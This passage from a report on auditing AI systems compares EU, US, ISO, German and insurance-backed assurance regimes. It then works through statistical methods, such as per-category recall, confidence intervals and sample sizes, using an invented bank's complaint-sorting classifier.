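### A later start, and standards still to come

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. In 2029, an auditor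 may well find an old screening tool that has no declared accuracy but does not breach these duties.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules apply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards at the Commission's request and missed their original 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, which covers quality management. It does not cover how to measure accuracy.

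A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An auditor should look for that reference before accepting a claim that a system "meets the harmonised standards". Until the standards on accuracy and robustness are available, the best criteria are the thresholds the provider set in advance, and an auditor who uses them should say in the report that the provider set them.

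### What replaced SR 11-7 in American banking

US bank regulators have worked on a similar problem for longer, because banks used statistical models well before modern AI. For fifteen years their main text was SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Consultants and vendors have cited it as a template for AI governance ever since.

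SR 11-7 is no longer in force. Its replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's cover letter lists SR 11-7 among the texts the new guidance supersedes. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the OCC's own version and the booklet its examiners used. An audit programme that still gives SR 11-7 as its criteria needs updating, because the new guidance differs in substance.

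| Subject | 2011 letter | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates a model | Generally staff who neither built nor use it and have no stake in the result | Technically competent people; the rigour of the review counts for more than the organisational structure |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Results persistently outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment or redevelopment "is warranted" | Adjustment or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
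| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Internal audit | Assesses the overall effectiveness of the bank's framework | Where it takes part, evaluates whether practices are rigorous and follow policy; generally does not repeat validation |

The new text is also explicitly unenforceable. Banks will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, though regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. An auditor therefore cannot report a "violation" of the guidance, but can report a violation of the bank's own policy if the bank has written the guidance into it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

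The 2026 guidance is looser about independence. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get things changed, but it no longer describes what relationship those experts should have to the model. The old wording was easier for an auditor to test because reporting lines are on record, unlike objectivity.

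Outcomes analysis is the part most like an evaluation. The bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened, for instance by checking predicted loan defaults against actual ones. This avoids some of the problems with reference labels, because nobody has to judge whether a borrower defaulted. However, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the outcomes cover only the people the model approved. An auditor who sees a good result should ask how the bank accounted for the rejected applicants.

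At the invented bank, the comparable outcome would be the team that finally resolved each complaint. That record would be easy to collect and would cover every message, but it would not show the error if a complaint went to the wrong team and that team resolved it. The guidance does not cover results by category or repeated runs, and each bank sets its own thresholds.

Under the 2026 guidance, internal auditors at banks generally check whether validation was rigorous and followed policy, and leave the validation itself to others. An internal audit report that finds the validation process sound is evidence about a control. It contains no new measurement of the model, so an external auditor who wants to know the recall still needs the validators' files. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported that risk managers warn the US is substituting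 auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. The worry is reasonable because internal auditors work for the bank.

### Generative AI falls outside the bank guidance

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. The invented bank's complaint sorter uses a language model, so it would almost certainly be out of scope. An older statistical classifier doing the same job might be in scope. The agencies add that a bank's general risk management should still guide its controls over anything the guidance excludes.

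On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of artificial intelligence. Since an executive order that September, the OCC has called AI "super intelligence". The framework, which the OCC acknowledges drafting with help from AI, is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It groups sixteen components under six pillars. The assurance pillar concerns evidence that controls continue to work, and covers testing, documentation, vendors and internal audit.

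The OCC's approach to risk would suit many auditors. A bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication counts for less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The framework also comes closer than the April guidance to addressing the two things a single score hides. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and banks may adjust metrics and thresholds to a system's expected variability. The firm also lists non-determinism, where a system tends to give different outputs for the same input, among the factors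 that may affect how often and how independently a bank checks the system. Monitoring for rare events as well as average performance could catch poor recall in a small complaint category.

The framework creates no requirements for banks, though, and nearly every verb in it is "may" or "could". An auditor can therefore use its questions but cannot require a bank to follow it. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the regulators' umbrella group had also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

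### Why an ISO 42001 certificate is not a test result

Outside banking, the document a vendor is most likely to produce is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, decide what to monitor and measure, carry out internal audits and correct problems. Its list of controls includes defining how to verify and validate each AI system, and the criteria for doing so.

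The organisation supplies all the numbers. Suppose the invented bank obtained this certificate and then found that one complaint category had recall of 70%. If staff recorded the shortfall, traced the cause and began to fix it, the management system would have worked as intended and the certificate could stand, even though the sorter was still failing the bank's policy. A certification auditor might object if nobody had measured recall by category, since the bank's own rule depends on it, but the finding would concern the missing measurement.

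An organisation seeking certification proposes which activities and sites its management system covers, and the certifier looks at a sample of the work within that scope. A large vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate that excludes the product a customer is buying, or that includes it even though the certifier never looked at its test results. The customer should ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted and explains any it left out.

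ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, and adds rules on what audit teams need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. These rules make a certificate better evidence that the management system exists and functions, but they don't require the certifier to test the AI itself.

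The 2015 edition of the general standard bars certified organisations from using the certification mark in any way that suggests a product conforms, and bars certifiers from letting clients put the mark on laboratory test reports. A vendor that prints its ISO/IEC 42001 mark beside an accuracy figure therefore risks implying that the product is certified, which the rule is meant to prevent. Product certification follows another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and needs product requirements to certify against.

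One strength of ISO certification is that ISO writes the standards but doesn't certify organisations or accredit certifiers. Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check the certifiers. Not every certifier is accredited, so it is worth checking whether the certificate names an accreditation body.

### Two German approaches to the system itself

Germany has two schemes that start from the AI system. The Federal Office for Information Security published one of them, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), in 2021 for AI services that customers use over the internet. Its criteria cover security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. The provider describes its service and controls, and a public accountant examines them under ISAE 3000. One type of report covers whether the controls are suitable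 on a given date. The other also covers whether they worked over a period, which makes it much better evidence, because a control can look suitable when it is installed and still fail in use.

IDW PS 861, issued in 2023 by Germany's institute of public auditors, is a standard for auditing any AI system, including those an organisation uses only internally. Management describes the system and the measures around it, and the auditor judges them against requirements for ethics and law, traceability, IT security and performance. The audit covers governance, data, the model, the application around it and the infrastructure. As with AIC4, the auditor may assess only whether the measures are suitable, or also whether they were effective over a period.

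At the invented bank, an ISO/IEC 42001 certification auditor would ask whether the bank has a process for setting and checking performance targets. An auditor under IDW PS 861 would instead ask whether this sorter has a performance target, whether the measures behind it work, and what the results show, and would include the sorter's performance in the audit conclusion.

Neither scheme sets the target or the number of repeated runs. Both rely heavily on testing the organisation's measures, so a report could still rest on the client's own evaluation. The criteria on bias or ethics may lead an auditor to examine results for different groups of people, but an auditor who wants results by type of complaint must first get them written into the bank's description. A reader needs the full report to see which metrics management chose. A statement on a website that the vendor "passed an AIC4 audit"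 omits those metrics. It also misdescribes an assurance report, which gives an opinion on described controls rather than a pass.

### SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1

American software vendors are more likely to offer a SOC 2 report. For this report, a certified public accountant examines a service provider's controls against the American Institute of CPAs' criteria for security and, optionally, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

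Processing integrity concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, but the criteria measure this against the provider's own objectives, so they may not cover an AI system's mistakes. If a vendor promises to return a category for every message within two seconds, the accountant can test that promise without checking whether the category is right. Many vendors leave processing integrity out altogether.

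AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, intended to cover what SOC 2 leaves out. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It requires technical testing at least every three months, a shorter interval than any other scheme here sets for tests of the system itself. These tests check for behaviour such as harmful outputs, false statements and unsafe use of tools.

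Quarterly testing helps because suppliers change their models often, and a yearly test can be out of date within weeks. But it doesn't replace running each test several times. If an agent gives false answers to 4% of questions in March and 6% in June, it may have become worse, or its rate may vary between 3% and 7% from one run to the next. A single run each quarter cannot show which explanation is right. AIUC-1 also does not set one accuracy threshold for every agent, and a single threshold would make little sense for products that range from customer service to coding.

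A 2026 offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The combination is sensible because SOC 2 deals mainly with the vendor's controls, while AIUC-1 tests the agent. Buyers should still read the two results separately. The accountant's opinion is backed by professional rules and liability, but it extends only to what the SOC 2 report covers, so it adds no authority to the agent's test results.

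Both let the vendor set the scope and pick the auditor, which weakens them. A vendor can submit its best-behaved agent, or a version without the riskiest tools, and can choose an auditor with a reputation for being easy to work with. Accountants at least face discipline from their profession if they are too lenient. AIUC-1 has a further problem because AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the auditors. AIUC wants the standard to spread, so an auditor that failed too many vendors could risk losing its accreditation.

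The defence is that an insurer has a reason to be strict, because weak tests lead to claims. This has some merit, and insurers did help develop safety testing for electrical goods and buildings. But the incentive exists only to the extent that AIUC or its insurance partners bear the losses, and only for harms that a policy covers. A job applicant whom an AI agent wrongly rejects may never find out, let alone make a claim. Accreditation by an outside body, which ISO certifiers can get, would answer the objection better.

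### The schemes compared

| Regime | What it covers | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Results by category | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, potentially discriminatory impacts | The provider, in advance | Usually the provider; a notified body for some systems | For groups of people | No number given |
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Performance against real outcomes | The bank | The bank's validators; internal audit reviews the process | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
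| OCC framework, 2026 | Depends on the use | The bank | OCC examiners | Suggests attention to rare harmful events | Suggests allowing for variability |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation decides to monitor | The organisation | A certification body | No | No |
| AIC4 | Controls over a cloud AI service, including its performance and bias | The provider | A public accountant | Through the bias criteria | No number given |
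| IDW PS 861 | The AI system and the measures around it | Management | A public accountant | If management's description includes them | No number given |
| SOC 2 | Controls, mainly over security | The service provider | A certified public accountant | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour in technical tests | No common accuracy figure | An auditor accredited by AIUC | By type of risk | New tests at least every three months |

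An auditor of the invented bank would get the most help by combining several rows. The bank could keep its 90% rule as the threshold and add an advance date like the EU Act's, a German-style assurance engagement, and fresh tests every quarter. The bank and the auditor could agree to all of this in the engagement terms without waiting for a law.

### The UK's roadmap for assessors

Better criteria are of little use if the people applying them are not competent or cannot examine the system. In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which covers outside firms that assess AI. The roadmap identifies skills, access to information and the quality of assessments as obstacles to a trustworthy market.

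Skills are a problem because one person seldom has all the expertise the work needs. To assess the invented bank's sorter, someone would have to understand language models, sampling, audit evidence and how banks handle complaints. The department plans a skills and competencies framework to set out what assessors need to know. The framework could later support professional certification or registration.

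Assessors often cannot get the data, models or internal records they need, partly because companies worry about security and trade secrets. This limits an audit more than any gap in the criteria. An assessor who can only send messages to the bank's sorter and read the answers can measure recall, but cannot discover that the bank dropped 150 awkward messages from its own test. The roadmap proposes guidance on what information assessors should receive for different kinds of work. The guidance would be voluntary, so a company could still refuse. The auditor would then have to either narrow the conclusion or turn down the job.

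Quality is the hardest of these to fix. Buyers of assurance have few ways to tell a careful assessor from a careless one, and the careless one is usually cheaper. The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment methods and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with individuals, because certifying methods and accrediting firms require agreed technical standards, and those were still immature. As a first step, it promised to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

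## Results by category and the size of the test sample

This table breaks down the invented bank's 94.6% result by category, for comparison with the policy's 90% minimum. The last column shows how uncertain each category's result is, given the number of messages it is based on.

| Category (invented bank) | Messages | Correct | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 900 | 873 | 97.0% | 95.7% to 98.0% |
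| Service | 600 | 576 | 96.0% | 94.1% to 97.4% |
| Fraud | 300 | 279 | 93.0% | 89.5% to 95.6% |
| Vulnerable customers | 160 | 136 | 85.0% | 78.5% to 90.1% |
| Discrimination | 40 | 28 | 70.0% | 53.5% to 83.4% |

The system misses three in ten discrimination complaints. This hardly affects the overall score, because only 2% of the messages are about discrimination. If the system had got all 40 discrimination complaints wrong, the bank could still have reported 93.2%.

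deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a formula for how large a failing group can be before the total reveals it. Suppose the group has error rate p_G, everyone else has error rate p_0, and the limit for the total is τ. The total stays within the limit as long as the group's share of cases is below (τ − p_0) / (p_G − p_0). At the invented bank, the error rate outside discrimination is 96 / 1,960, or 4.9%, so the share is (10 − 4.9) / (30 − 4.9), or about 20%. Discrimination complaints could make up a fifth of the bank's messages before the total fell below 90%.

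### What the ISO specification asks for

The main international text on measuring classifiers is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). The specification includes a worked example with the same problem as the bank's, in which a three-class classifier is right 85.92% of the time overall but has a recall of only 29.15% on the smallest class.

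The example also shows how "accuracy by category" can mislead auditors. One way to calculate it is to count how often the system correctly decides whether an item belongs to the class. The smallest class scores 89.40% on that measure because most items belong to other classes and the system usually leaves them out of this one. An auditor should ask specifically for recall, or better still for the full table of labels against outputs.

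The specification describes several ways to average results across classes and requires evaluators to justify their choice. A macro-average gives every class equal weight, which suits cases where the classes matter equally. The invented bank's macro-averaged recall is 88.2%, well below 94.6%. But a macro-average can also hide a failure. For example, four categories at 97% and one at 70% average 91.6%. The bank's rule applies to the lowest-scoring category, so no average can show compliance.

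TS 4213 calls for the size and composition of the test data, the method behind the reference labels, and the counts of correct and incorrect results. It sets no pass mark and no minimum number of items per class, and most of its statistical tests are for comparing classifiers with each other. An auditor can use it to decide what a report should contain, but needs other methods to decide whether 28 out of 40 is a breach.

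TS 4213 is being revised. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered on 29 May 2026 and, as its title suggests, covers more kinds of task than the current version. Auditors who cite TS 4213 as criteria should give the year of the version they used.

### Intervals for small categories

A different sample of 40 discrimination complaints would probably have given a different recall. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true recall in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The intervals in the table use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method. For discrimination, the interval runs from 53.5% to 83.4%. If the true recall were 53.5%, there would be a 2.5% chance of a result of 28 or more out of 40, and if it were 83.4%, there would be a 2.5% chance of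 28 or fewer.

Discrimination clearly fails the bank's 90% rule, because its whole interval is below 90%. Fees and service clearly pass. The result for vulnerable customers is inconclusive, because measured recall is 85% but the interval extends to 90.1%. Fraud is also inconclusive, since its measured recall is 93% but its interval starts at 89.5%.

The vulnerable-customer result is so close that it depends on the choice of method. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 78.7% to 89.7%, which would make the category a failure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones tend to be wider than necessary. An auditor could also use a one-sided test, which checks only whether recall is too low. If true recall were 90%, the chance of 24 or more misses in 160 messages would be 2.9%, so an auditor willing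 to accept a 5% risk of wrongly failing the category would fail it. Because all of these methods are defensible, the audit plan should name one before anyone sees the results. An auditor using the exact two-sided interval would report that the result was inconclusive and ask for more messages. If recall stayed at 85% in a sample of 320, the upper limit would fall to about 89%.

The textbook confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n is the number of test items, is the one to avoid because it relies on the central limit theorem and works well only with large samples. When a system gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals of this type captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier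 Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found that when recall was high and there were fewer than 50 cases, the intervals often captured the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

A perfect score can mean little when the sample is small. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on questions about anomaly detection, but with only seven questions, the Wilson interval runs from 64.6% to 100%. The paper does report that interval, whereas only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a finding cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). Arawjo's own software gives no statistics for samples under 15.

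All of these intervals assume that the test items are independent, but complaints often aren't. If one customer sends three messages in the same style, the system may get all three wrong for the same reason. Anglin describes a correction that divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of texts per person and ρ measures how similar the system's results are across one person's texts. With three messages per customer and a ρ of 0.1, the bank's 160 vulnerable-customer messages would count as about 133 independent ones, which would widen the interval and make the result for that category even less conclusive.

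An interval also makes sense only for a claim about messages beyond the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Executive Gov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. The bank's recall on the 40 discrimination messages in its test was 70%, with no sampling uncertainty. Its policy is about the complaints customers actually send, so the auditor needs the interval and needs the bank to have drawn the 40 messages fairly.

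### How many cases an auditor needs

PCAOB's *AS 2315* is the US standard for how financial auditors judge error rates from samples. When testing a control, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest error rate at which the auditor can still rely on the control as planned. The standard suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants a lot of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other evidence will support the sample results. The hypothetical bank's 90% rule implies a tolerable miss rate of 10% in each category.

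Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. If the true miss rate were exactly 10%, the chance of finding no misses in n true cases would be 0.90ⁿ. The auditor needs that chance to be 5% or less:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.90) = 28.4

So a sample with 29 actual discrimination complaints and no misses is enough. If the auditor allows one miss, the sample needs 46 such complaints, because the chance of finding at most one miss must be 5% or less. At the invented bank, only one message in 50 is a discrimination complaint.

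| Misses allowed | True cases needed | Messages to label if 2% are true cases | Chance that a system with 95% true recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,450 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 2,300 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 3,050 | 41% |
| 11 | 179 | 8,950 | 81% |

The last column gives a reason to use a sample larger than 29. A system with 95% recall comfortably meets the policy, yet it would fail the smallest test about three times in four. The PCAOB treats wrongly rejecting a good control mainly as an efficiency problem, because the auditor will do more work and ordinarily reach the right answer, but that is less reassuring if the bank has already switched the system off.

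The bank's own test had 40 discrimination messages, so it could have shown compliance in that category only with a perfect score. A sample this small can rarely show compliance, though it can reveal a serious failure, as it did here.

The standard's example is a sample of 60 with a tolerable rate of 5%. With no errors, the auditor may conclude that the risk is acceptably low. With one error, the conclusion is a matter of judgement. With two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of one error or none in 60 would be about 19%, so an auditor who accepted a sample with one error would have much less than 95% confidence.

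The size of the whole population has almost no effect on the sample size needed, unless the population is very small. A bank with two million complaints needs about the same sample size as a bank with twenty thousand. Auditors may also choose a sample size by judgement instead of a formula, but the PCAOB expects it to be comparable to, or larger than, that of a well-designed statistical sample.

Two of the standard's other rules also suit AI tests. An auditor who cannot examine a selected item ordinarily counts it as an error. Under this rule, a bank that dropped 150 messages as too ambiguous to label would start with up to 150 errors. Under the second rule, the auditor considers the nature and cause of errors as well as their number. Twelve missed discrimination complaints with nothing in common would be a different finding from twelve that all described a refused loan.

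### Most benchmarks are too small by category

Public benchmarks often have fewer than 29 items in a category. Bowyer and colleagues give the sizes of several benchmarks. CUAD, a test of contract understanding, has 510 documents across 25 types of contract, or about 20 per type. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, or about 13 per category, and some categories had fewer than three. LiveBench had more, with an average of 55 examples per task, which would allow one miss but not two at a tolerable rate of 10%.

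A benchmark usually has too few items in each category for a supplier to show from the category scores that its model meets a minimum in each one, though the small number of items may not matter for comparing models.

Anglin gives the number of true cases needed to estimate recall to within a given margin, which is more informative than a pass or fail result. Measuring a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points either way takes roughly 140 true cases, and a recall of 70% takes 320. If 2% of messages are true cases, an evaluator would need to label about 7,000 messages for the first estimate and 16,000 for the second.

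deVadoss simulated a similar problem with a 5% limit on failures. A group with 1% of the cases failed 15% of the time, and everyone else failed 2% of the time. An audit of 400 random cases passed the system with probability 0.849, and an audit of 1,600 passed it almost every time. To have an 80% chance of approving the group when it really is acceptable, the auditor would need 312 cases from it, and therefore 31,200 cases in total. The study is purely synthetic, but the arithmetic applies to any system. deVadoss concludes that an ordinary audit of the total is no evidence at all about the small group. That goes slightly too far, since even a handful of cases can expose a very bad result, but it is right about evidence of success.

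### Finding what the system missed

Financial auditors test separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether any transactions are missing from the record. The PCAOB calls these assertions occurrence and completeness. For the discrimination team's queue, precision measures occurrence and recall measures completeness.

The auditor has to look for missed complaints outside the queue, just as an auditor has to look outside a ledger for debts missing from it. Suppose the invented bank receives 100,000 messages and 2% of them, or 2,000, are discrimination complaints. With 70% recall, the system flags 1,400 and misses 600, which is about one in 164 of the roughly 98,600 unflagged messages. To find about 30 missed complaints, the auditor has to read about 5,000 unflagged messages. Even then, the number found could easily have been 20 or 43 by chance, so the estimate of recall ranges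 from about 62% to 78%.

Searching the unflagged messages for words such as "race" or "disability" and reading only those that staff later moved to another team are both good ways to find missed complaints. Neither can show how many there are, because the complaints that are hardest to search for may also be the ones the system misses. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that random tests rarely detect harm to small groups and recommends adapting the choice of test cases to cover rare ones.

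An auditor can do this and still estimate a rate by dividing the messages into groups, sampling each group at random and projecting each result separately. The sampling standard permits this method. Suppose a keyword search picks out 5,000 of the unflagged messages, and these contain 480 of the 600 misses. A random sample of 300 of these would find about 29 misses. The other 93,600 messages would still contain 120 misses, and a random sample of 1,000 would find about one. The auditor cannot skip the second group, because nobody knows in advance that it contains only 120 misses.

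### Choosing categories before the test

The invented bank could merge categories so that none of them fails. Service and discrimination together have 604 correct out of 640, or 94.4%. Fraud and vulnerable customers together have 415 out of 460, or 90.2%. With fees at 97%, all three resulting categories would measure above 90%, even though the bank's outputs would be the same.

The auditor should therefore look for a list of categories dated before the test. deVadoss wants the regulator to set the categories, and calls choosing them afterwards gerrymandering. If no regulator does this, the bank can choose them, but it should be able to justify each boundary. Good reasons for a separate category include different legal duties, a different harm from mistakes, a different team handling the cases, and a history of errors. The number of cases also matters, but a small, dangerous category needs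 a larger sample rather than being merged with another.

Evaluators often split results only by age, sex or ethnicity. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) shows what this can miss. The study examined predictions about Alzheimer's disease that came with a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. The ranges met their target overall, but a standard method fell short for the highest-risk group in 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and confidence level tested. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups at clinical risk and zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, so an auditor who had checked only the demographic groups would have found little wrong. The study covered medical predictions, and its figures don't measure how well a system sorts complaints.

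The bank might find it useful to split the discrimination category between customers who use the word "discrimination" and customers who only describe what happened. The second kind is probably harder for the system and could account for most of the 12 misses.

### Weighting errors by harm

Of the bank's 108 errors, 27 are in fees, 24 in service, 21 in fraud, 24 in vulnerable customers and 12 in discrimination. A fee complaint that arrives a day late may do the customer very little harm, but leaving a suicidal customer's message in the fees queue for a week could have terrible consequences.

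One way to account for this is to give each error points according to its category. Suppose the bank gives one point to each error in fees and service, five to each error in fraud, and ten to each error in vulnerable customers and discrimination. The system's errors then total 516 points, and 360 of those points come from the last two categories, which contain a tenth of the messages.

A second supplier offers a hypothetical system that makes 120 errors: 45 in fees, 40 in service, 21 in fraud, 10 in vulnerable customers and 4 in discrimination. Its overall score is lower, at 94.0%, but it has only 330 points and its measured recall is at least 90% in every category. A bank that chose by overall score would buy the first system, which is more harmful and breaks the bank's policy.

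The weights are subjective, but an unweighted score also has weights, since it treats every error as equally bad. It is better for someone responsible for customers to write the weights down before the results arrive. The auditor can then test whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. In this example, the two systems would tie if errors in the last two categories counted about 1.5 points each, with the other weights unchanged, so the conclusion is fairly robust.

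TS 4213 offers a simpler tool called F-beta, which combines precision p and recall r in one number:

F_β = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + r)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall than to precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. In the earlier hypothetical test of job applicants, with precision of 67% and recall of 80%, the F-beta score is 72.7% when β is 1 and 76.9% when β is 2. F-beta is convenient for comparing systems, but it doesn't show which wrong category a case was put in, and few managers could say whether their β should be 2 or 3.

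Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that their composite scores used different rules, including equal weights, weights by subject and weights by difficulty. An auditor who receives a single "safety score" from someone else should therefore ask for the weights and the component scores. A weighted score also cannot replace a minimum for each category, because a good result in one category can offset a bad result in another.

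### Chance findings

The more categories an auditor tests, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing each category, the risk of wrongly failing at least one is up to 23% with five categories (1 − 0.95⁵) and up to 64% with 20.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each finding. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with all the others and uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false finding by the number of comparisons. This comparison tests whether a group does worse than the rest, but a bank's category can do worse than the rest and still meet a 90% rule.

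TS 4213 also describes a correction that it calls Bonferroni, although the formula is the slightly less strict version usually credited to Holm. The auditor starts with the category that has the strongest evidence of failure, which for the invented bank is discrimination. If true recall were 90%, the chance of 12 or more misses in 40 would be about 0.04%. This is far below the corrected limit of 5% / 5, or 1%, so discrimination fails even after the correction. The next category is vulnerable customers, where the chance is 2.9%. This is above the limit of 5% / 4, or 1.25%, so the category remains inconclusive whichever of the earlier interval methods the auditor prefers.

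An auditor does not need to correct for multiple tests when giving a positive opinion that every category complies. Each category has to pass its own test, so adding categories makes a false pass less likely. It also makes a good system less likely to pass, so the auditor needs larger samples to compensate.

Retesting creates the same problem. A bank that fails, makes a small change and tests again on new messages gets another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 rounds that included some systems exactly at the failure limit, which should not have passed. When every round used the same test, at least one such system passed in 23% of the sequences. Halving the accepted risk each round cut this to about 1%, but it also meant approving only 21% of the acceptable systems. An auditor should at least ask how many attempts came before the one in the report. Results can also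 vary between repeated runs on the same messages, which is a separate issue.

### When the mix of cases changes

The overall share correct depends on the mix of messages as well as on recall in each category. Suppose that next year 30% of the invented bank's messages are about fees, 20% each about service, fraud and vulnerable customers, and 10% about discrimination. If recall in every category stayed the same, the overall share correct would fall from 94.6% to 90.9%.

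Precision also changes with the share of complaints that are about discrimination. Suppose the system wrongly sends 0.5% of all other complaints to the discrimination team. If 2% of 100,000 complaints are about discrimination, the team receives 1,400 correctly and 490 wrongly, for a precision of 74%. If the share drops to 1%, it receives 700 correctly and 495 wrongly, and precision falls to 59%. An auditor who sees precision fall should check whether the mix of complaints has changed before concluding that the model has got worse.

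The organisation that supplies the test also has a reason to choose a favourable mix. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments in which the company declared its own mix of cases and the auditor sampled from it. Deployments that should have failed had a 0.2% chance of passing when the company declared its mix honestly, and a 45.7% chance when it skewed the mix fully towards easy cases. deVadoss proposes a financial penalty for declaring a mix that differs from real traffic. A simpler option for an auditor of one bank is to count the messages in each category in a random sample of recent messages, then use those counts to recalculate the total from the recall in each category.

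Recalculation works only if recall within each category is stable. If the bank starts to use automated credit decisions, customers may begin to complain about unfair algorithms, a kind of discrimination complaint that may be new to the system. Discrimination complaints could remain 2% of messages while recall for them fell well below 70%. The auditor would need new labelled messages to find out whether this had happened.

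## Variation between repeated runs

The invented bank's figure of 28 discrimination complaints caught out of 40 comes from a single run of the test. Suppose the bank runs the same 40 complaints through the same system four more times, with the same instructions and settings, and the system catches 30, 27, 29 and 28. Recall looks fairly steady, staying between 67.5% and 75%, but the results for individual complaints are much less so. The system catches 23 complaints in all five runs and misses 8 in all five, but the other 9 go to the right team in some runs and the wrong team in others.

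### Why the same message can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains how a setting called temperature controls the choice. When the temperature is above zero, the software picks at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. At zero, it picks the most probable token, so the output should in theory be the same every time.

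Suppose the bank's sorter gives a discrimination complaint a 55% probability of the label "discrimination" and a 45% probability of "service". At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the complaint would go to the wrong team in 45% of runs. At a temperature of 0, it would always go to the right team, but if the two probabilities were reversed, it would always go to the wrong one.

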